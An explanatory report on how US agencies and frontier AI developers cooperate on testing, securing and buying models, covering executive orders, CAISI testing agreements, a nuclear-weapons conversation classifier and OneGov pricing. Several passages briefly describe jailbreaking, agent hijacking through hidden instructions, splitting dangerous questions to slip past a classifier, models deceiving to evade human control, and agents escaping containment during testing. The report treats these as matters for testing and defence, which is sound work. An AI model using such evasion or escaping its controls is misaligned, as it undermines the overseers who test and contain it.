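# How governments and frontier AI developers cooperate on deploying and securing advanced models

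## The agencies, the developers and the instruments that bind them

The United States government buys the most capable AI models for its own agencies, tests some of them before release, and negotiates with the companies that build them over how they are secured and who may use them. This rests mainly on promises, agreements, contracts, presidential orders and some older statutes, and very little on laws written for AI. These instruments differ greatly in what they can make a company do. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia have their own arrangements.

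### Why governments want frontier models and fear them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its maker is called a frontier developer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials writing rules for these models have defined them in different ways. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied to models more powerful overall than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Three months later President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a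 serious risk to security, the economy or public health. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower and defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Biden's order gave three examples of the danger: a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws, or use deception to evade human control. The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards (the training, filters and access limits that stop it from helping with dangerous requests).

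Much of the demand comes from the same abilities, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker also finds them for the people who have to patch them. The 2023 text noted that cyber capabilities might be worth keeping for defence. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff would no longer work with weaker models than the public has.

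In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service compared frontier models with sensors, lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and which states control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The comparison holds only partly, because a laser stays the same after it is sold, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can alter it or switch it off. Trump's memorandum treats this power as a separate danger and requires agencies to ensure, by contract clause or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

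### From the 2023 pledges to the AI Action Plan

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments to the White House, eight in total, in July 2023. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information on risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The promises that mentioned particular models covered only systems more powerful than those already released, so they applied to no product available on the day of the announcement. The Associated Press, in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), observed that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming an auditor or anyone to hold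 the companies accountable.

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. No such federal rules have followed, so the pledges may still apply as written, although the administration that collected them left office in January 2025.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed federal agencies to work on the same problems. He gave the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines on red-teaming and secure development, and asked it to work with the Energy Department on testing environments. He also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to have Commerce require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST's testing body, the US AI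 Safety Institute, remained in place and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America's AI Action Plan*, summarised its three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. Most of the plan concerns matters such as data-centre permits and the electricity grid, but two points matter most for relations with developers. The Commerce Department would keep working with them to understand national-security risks, above all weapons of mass destruction, and the government would widen and enforce its export controls.

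Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, but policy changed less than that suggests. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It also finds that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Biden's.

### Five instruments, from pledge to statute

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no other party can sue to enforce. The most likely enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), pointed out that the FTC can treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and has done so with other companies. Whether it would do so here depends on political will. The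 Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

A voluntary pledge can still have consequences for a company. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) argued that such commitments can come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also a pledge, but officials and signatories have since set some dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

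Developers also make promises that no government asked for. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which protections it applies as its models grow more capable. Typically, the company names capabilities that would worry it, tests for them, and promises to tighten security or access when a model shows them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic then rewrote it, and Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival. But Anthropic didn't need any government body's approval to make it, so officials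 could not rely on the original promise staying in place.

A memorandum or testing agreement has two named parties and some detail. NIST signed the first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*), and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Government staff can evaluate models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST calls the product improvements that follow "voluntary", so a bad result does not in itself oblige a developer to fix or withhold anything.

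The usual remedy for a breach of such an agreement is to leave it. NIST's template for research partnerships at its cybersecurity centre lets either side end the agreement on 30 days' written notice, though CAISI's agreements may have different terms. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

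A procurement contract gives both parties rights that a court will enforce. The government can terminate for default, when the supplier fails to perform, or for convenience, when it no longer wants the deal. A supplier can bring a claim before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Contract terms can also govern how a model behaves. Alongside the Action Plan, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write contracts that make a vendor pay to decommission its model if it breaches those standards and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time. Arnold & Porter warned that developers might have to build separate models for federal customers. Other terms govern what the customer may do. The most disputed of these is "all lawful uses", which lets the government use a model for any lawful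 purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits.

An executive order or presidential memorandum is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. In Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, for example, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter reads the order as placing no obligation on private parties and carrying no penalty. Officials who ignore an order answer to the president. A company cannot sue to enforce an order on the basis of the order alone, because such orders routinely end with a clause denying any enforceable right. The next president can cancel an order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's.

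An order may therefore matter less to a company that sells nothing to the government than a contract does to one that sells a great deal. The order still ranks above the contract because it can direct many agencies at once, and because agencies pass its requirements on to contractors. In NSPM-11, Trump directed the heads of national-security agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The directive also covers companies' work as subcontractors, and waivers last a year at most. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's broad principles to become contract requirements in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

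Statutory powers bind a company whether or not it has agreed to anything, and two matter most here. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. Wilful violations are crimes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Procurement law lets an agency issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that allows it to exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and from those of its contractors. The finding of risk is enough, without proof that the supplier broke a promise, and a supplier that disagrees has to challenge it, in court if necessary.

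Congress wrote these powers broadly, which leaves officials much room to loosen or tighten them. Chips are the best-documented case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. In November, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The administration needed no new statute for any of this or, in June 2026, to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. However, the Congressional Research Service presents requiring developers to submit models for testing before release as a choice for Congress.

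### Who does what in Washington

Few agencies hold more than one or two of these instruments, so a developer's relationship with the government depends heavily on which agency it is dealing with.

| Body | What it does here | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Buys for civilian agencies; runs OneGov, a programme of government-wide software deals negotiated directly with suppliers | Contracts |
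| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Sets the rules by which agencies buy and govern AI | Guidance to agencies |
| CAISI, in NIST at the Commerce Department | Tests models before and after release; serves as industry's main point of contact | Testing agreements |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Grants or refuses export licences; keeps the Entity List | Statutory power |
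| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Pentagon | Measures models' cyber capabilities in secret; decides which are covered frontier models | Classified assessments; security partnerships |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Homeland Security Department | Directs the defence of civilian federal systems; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Binding directives to agencies; services |
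| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Voluntary collaboration |
| Pentagon | Buys and uses models for military work; can exclude suppliers | Contracts; statutory power |
| Energy Department | Applies AI to national-security work through its Genesis Mission; helps secure developers' technology | Partnerships with companies |
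| White House offices, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and national security assistants | Draft and coordinate policy; negotiate pledges | Orders, memoranda, pledges |

In October 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force belongs in the last row of the table.

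CAISI has the broadest dealings with developers but very little power over them. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think proximity to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre has a new name, given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, but most of the relevant documents call it CAISI.

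The NSA needs no agreement with a developer to assess its model. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may decline to hand over a model for early testing, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The NSA may or may not tell the developer the result.

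## Testing agreements with the Commerce Department and joint work on safeguards

Unlike the NSA, CAISI needs the developer's consent to test a frontier model before release, and it negotiates an agreement with each company separately. Five developers have signed agreements, but the texts are not public, so outsiders know the terms only from NIST's short announcements and press reports.

### From two developers to five

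The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under the next administration. In May 2026 NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but it did not publish the changes. CAISI's mandate gives some idea of their direction. NIST says the centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compares American systems with foreign ones, and looks for backdoors in adversaries' models.

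Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing agreements on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, noted that Anthropic was then in talks with officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Within weeks the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, gave no explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished Executive Order 14409.

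The agreements seem to have remained in effect after the deletion. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as before. In late June, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* still listed the three companies among those giving the government early access.

Reuters, relaying a New York Times report, described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement and said the administration had been pressing it by e-mail to accept voluntary reviews. Meta replied that it was still working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have publicly confirmed a signing since, so Meta should not yet be counted among the developers with agreements.

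In late November 2026, the centre's home page had no news of a sixth developer. CAISI has also signed other kinds of agreement with organisations that do not build frontier models. NIST lists a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and a memorandum on AI evaluation with the General Services Administration.

### What happens in an evaluation

The developer first gives testers access to a model, often a version with weakened safeguards that is never released to the public. A finished model refuses most dangerous requests, so asking it for help with a cyberattack mainly shows how well the refusals work. It reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals, or who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. Testers therefore need the version with weakened safeguards to measure capability, and the finished version to measure how hard its protections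 are to defeat.

IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, says that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it work through a long task. Testers have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best. They then read through hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, because the model may have passed a test by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

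AI agents, which are models that act on their own, are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass such a check even if it made a serious mistake along the way. In his view, there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world. The reliability of a low-risk finding from CAISI or anyone else therefore depends on how closely the testers examined the agent's steps.

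Staff from other agencies can take part. CAISI convenes a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce, through which they regularly give feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST has not spelled out when work moves into one. CAISI's own mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so the likely trigger is a test that needs another agency's secrets, such as information about weapons. (The NSA's classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is a separate exercise.)

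After testing, the developer can choose to use the findings to improve its product. The public learns much less. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests done both before and after release. NIST did not name the models, say how many had shown dangerous capabilities, or report whether any developer had changed or delayed a product as a result.

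The technical reports (model cards or system cards) that developers usually publish with each release could fill the gap. Transformer looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less than its British counterpart or reported its findings in confidence.

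### What CAISI has published

The fullest recent result is for a model that CAISI could test without an agreement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI compared the model's results on a set of evaluations with those of American models. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

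CAISI put the models on a single scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve it about 91% of the time. The same lead raises the success rate less on a task that the weaker model almost always solves, because there is little room left to improve. CAISI also gave 95% confidence intervals, which show how much of a gap between two models could be noise.

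NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaking and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Jailbreaking is wording a request so that the model drops its refusals, and agent hijacking is hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. But CAISI tested only jailbreaks that work through prompts. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards in other ways, so a good score is much less reassuring than it would be for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

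In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times. NIST nevertheless released the GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, and in late November they were still the only news item on the centre's page. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, so the GLM-5.2 release appears to be an exception to the halt rather than the end of it. CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also covered an open-weight Chinese model. Such reports inform the public about foreign competitors but provide little information about the American models that CAISI sees early.

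The American and British institutes first evaluated a model together when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry. A memorandum of understanding commits them to share research and model testing. A second team can catch what the first one misses, and since the British institute has far more staff, CAISI probably has more to gain from the arrangement. Transformer judges that the British institute has been better at the work and routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook.

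### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

The clearest case of joint work on a safeguard came from the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had since built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, to identify conversations that might concern the development of nuclear weapons.

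Neither the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) nor Anthropic could have built the filter alone. The NNSA knows which questions suggest that someone is working on a nuclear weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified, and the agency has no access to what users ask Claude. Anthropic has the conversations and the engineers but lacks the weapons expertise, and it could not simply hand its users' chats to a security agency. Because a physics student and someone trying to build a bomb may ask similar questions, a filter based on Anthropic's guesses would have been too strict or too loose.

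NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. They then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it without using real chats, they generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some benign, based on examples from the NNSA. They generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts against the correct labels, Anthropic refined it, and they repeated the cycle.

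In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed weapons prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole set, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of it (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts in all, about 220 concerned weapons, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were benign.

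Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that the classifier never raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in twenty. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because real attempts are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 such conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, leaving reviewers with roughly ten false alarms for each real attempt.

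The detection rate may overstate how well the classifier handles unfamiliar prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Even if no single prompt served both purposes, prompts from a common source tend to resemble one another, and a classifier usually does better on familiar material. The published rates also don't measure how well it handles a patient user who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

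Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it made some mistakes. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to show that these were harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because the red-teamers did not know the classifier was running and so did not write their prompts with it in mind. But Anthropic gave no count of these prompts and no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic, so the claim that the classifier works well in use depends on the company's own account.

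Still, the partnership produced a safeguard that runs on a commercial product. No comparable result can be shown publicly for most of CAISI's evaluations. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own versions with the NNSA, though no rule requires them to.

### Secrecy, exit and size

Critics of CAISI's agreements object that the public cannot read them. Test results are kept private for good reasons: a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with an attack would help attackers, and a company will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if its rivals may read about it. These reasons apply much less to the agreements' terms. Attackers would gain nothing from knowing how long before release the testers get a model, who sees the findings, or how much notice a company must give before leaving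 the agreement.

The administration has been just as guarded about the separate voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

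Another objection is that companies can walk away, though so far they have had reasons to stay. OpenAI has urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and increase its funding. One likely motive is that companies would rather deal with a civilian body that knows the technology than with security officials who might delay a release. Anthropic's agreement survived much greater strain. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. CAISI still continued to deal with the company. Officials briefed Burns's successor, Chris Fall, on the capabilities of Mythos, and his staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted it that June.

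Those tests appear to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision, which is a more serious weakness than the risk that a developer leaves. The agreements give CAISI early access to models but no say in what happens to them, and nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, and CAISI was only peripherally involved. Hindustan Times noted that the section on AI threats in NSPM-11, issued the same month, mentions security officials but not CAISI.

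FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI's funding of $10 million a year has not risen since fiscal 2024. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs about ten times as much. IFP's estimate is slightly lower.

| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
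| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, as the House science committee approved it in June 2026 |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the cost of all CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's own estimate of the need |

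The two smallest figures for CAISI's budget, $10 million and $15 million, account for the disagreement in press reports about the gap with Britain. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much as CAISI. Eight times $10 million and almost six times $15 million both put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

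A current headcount is harder to find. Transformer reported that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, but gave neither number. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts, so CAISI probably has fewer technical staff than that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources because the specialists it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

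CAISI's defenders can argue that it does a lot with few people. According to Transformer, its staff include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. It can also borrow expertise from other agencies. In October 2026 it worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises them, and they include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government.

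That answer is weaker than it was in the spring, because Fall resigned after a few months and the head of NIST has been doubling as acting director, as the Associated Press reported in November. Other staff have left too. Money would help to replace them, but Transformer reported that House rules kept the science committee from authorising more than $20 million. Obernolte proposed $100 million during the committee's session, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need.

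His bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and leave its powers much as they are. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license independent auditors and require frontier developers to use one, though developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

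## Buying AI models for civilian agencies and national laboratories

A civilian agency can buy a frontier model that CAISI has never tested. In *Buy SI*, its guide and price list for federal buyers, the General Services Administration tells agencies to check a product's security authorisation and start with a small group of users, but it doesn't ask for a CAISI evaluation. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The terms of the purchase therefore mostly determine what an agency can demand of a developer.

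### How a model reaches an agency

An agency needs a contract to order from. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it in August 2025. OneGov deals then set one price for every eligible agency. For decades, agencies had negotiated separately for the same software and often paid different prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer" because a single buyer can get economies of scale that 50 separate agencies cannot.

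The product also needs a security authorisation from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services for the whole government. GSA tells agencies to buy only from cloud providers that have this authorisation or are in the process of getting it. Agencies can use services authorised at FedRAMP High, the strictest level, for sensitive but unclassified work. The review covers how well a service protects data and does not test whether a model's answers are accurate.

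Developers have to report significant changes to an authorised product. When Anthropic added a desktop application to Claude for Government, FedRAMP required a formal change notification, according to the company's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*. Anthropic offered agencies' security teams the notification and a summary of a penetration test (a simulated break-in), but only under a non-disclosure agreement.

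After FedRAMP's review, an agency official makes the final decision on whether to grant an authority to operate, which means accepting the remaining risk of running the product on the agency's systems. GSA advises agencies to build on an authority that another agency has already granted, which saves repeating the work.

Agencies can then buy the model directly from the developer, through a reseller, or through a cloud provider they already pay. One reseller, Carahsoft, had the exclusive right to sell Anthropic's $1 offer. Among cloud providers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud both offer Claude in environments with FedRAMP High authorisation. A model may become available through these routes at different times. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported that Amazon's government cloud had Fable 5.1 about a week before Anthropic announced it on its own platform.

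According to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered an 85-day Claude pilot from Carahsoft in July 2026 for a total of $1. The FCC had begun a similar pilot in February but cancelled it in March, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge later blocked Trump's order.

### From one dollar to pay-per-use

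OpenAI made the first of the near-free offers on 6 August 2025. It offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, with 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, according to GSA (2025). Anthropic matched the price six days later and included Congress and the courts. Later that month, Google asked for $0.47 per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. In September, xAI offered a lower price of $0.42, according to GSA (2025).

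Anthropic originally charged $1 per agency for Claude, though press reports disagree about the price. GSA (2025) listed "Access for $1 Per Agency" among the main terms in its release on the deal, and the FCC's order is consistent with that. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* put the price at $1 per user, as did other outlets. The per-user figure appeared in reports on a September 2026 update to GSA's website, so GSA may have described the offer differently when Anthropic extended it to the end of October. The difference would hardly affect an agency's budget, since an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $10,000 at most.

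The agreement of 27 October 2026 gives government bodies 40% off Claude's token-based prices. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the developer charges for both. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reported that the agreement covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the programming interface agencies use to build Claude into their own software. Agencies do not have to spend a minimum amount. State, local, tribal and territorial governments can buy on the same terms, which the 2025 offer did not allow. OpenAI had moved to similar pricing on 1 October, with a bigger discount.

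| Developer | First OneGov price, 2025 | Price on GSA's list, 25 November 2026 | State and local governments included now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Yes |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | No |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | No |

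States can also make their own deals. In June 2026 the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced an agreement that gives California's state agencies and local governments free training and half-price Claude licences, charged per seat. A Californian city can now choose between half-price seats and discounted tokens, depending on how its staff work.

Suppose 1,000 employees of a federal agency use Claude. 900 ask occasional questions and each use $5 worth of tokens a month at list prices. The other 100 are programmers who run long tasks and each use $200 worth. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Under the 2025 offer, the agency would have paid $1 for the year. At list prices, its usage would cost $24,500 a month, or $294,000 a year, and the 40% discount would reduce that to $176,400.

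The 100 programmers account for about 82% of that bill. If another 100 employees start working the way they do, the yearly cost rises to $316,800, even though the number of users stays the same. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quoted Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester, who wrote that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of costs. Gartner, another research firm, added that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict.

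OpenAI's terms would particularly suit an agency with many light users. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that the company was also waiving its licence fee of $15 per user per month. For the same 1,000 employees, the waiver would save $180,000 a year, compared with $147,000 from the token discount if OpenAI's list prices were the same as Anthropic's.

Anthropic addresses unpredictable bills with a spending cap. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (2026), an agency that uses Claude for Government commits a fixed amount and cannot exceed it, and its administrators can set limits for each group of users. The cap protects the budget, but an agency that uses up its allowance by June must find more money or have its staff stop using the model.

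By late October 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it from AI agreements. GSA (2026), the earlier announcement of the OpenAI deal, did not explain how the agency calculates such figures. If GSA compares the near-free offers with list prices, the total includes software that agencies would never have bought at full price, and most of the claimed savings were never in their budgets.

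Anthropic estimates that its new agreement, which includes a 40% discount, could save the government $1 billion. Saving that much would require usage worth $2.5 billion at list prices, so the estimate is in effect also a forecast that governments could pay Anthropic $1.5 billion.

### The rules agencies buy under

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general rules in two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, directs agencies to adopt AI faster but requires extra precautions, such as testing beforehand and human oversight, for "high-impact" uses that affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on purchasing, directs agencies to protect government data, avoid lock-in to one vendor, and favour American AI. GSA cites both memoranda in its announcements of OneGov deals.

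Trump's July 2025 order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" added a requirement that is much harder to put into a contract than one a buyer can check, such as where a supplier stores data, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. GSA tried to turn these policies into standard contract language in 2026 and rewrote its clause twice after industry objected.

GSA sent suppliers the first draft of the clause on 6 March and gave them two weeks to comment. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) directed contracting officers to insert the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. The draft banned AI components from foreign entities and gave the government a licence to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out weeks earlier over a similar term, "all lawful uses", and the draft would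 have extended such terms to civilian agencies' contracts.

In FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, Kelsey Hayes, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, called the attempt to put the government's preferences above commercial terms "jaw-dropping". Others objected to GSA putting a major policy into a routine update of its schedule contracts instead of a formal rulemaking. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April.

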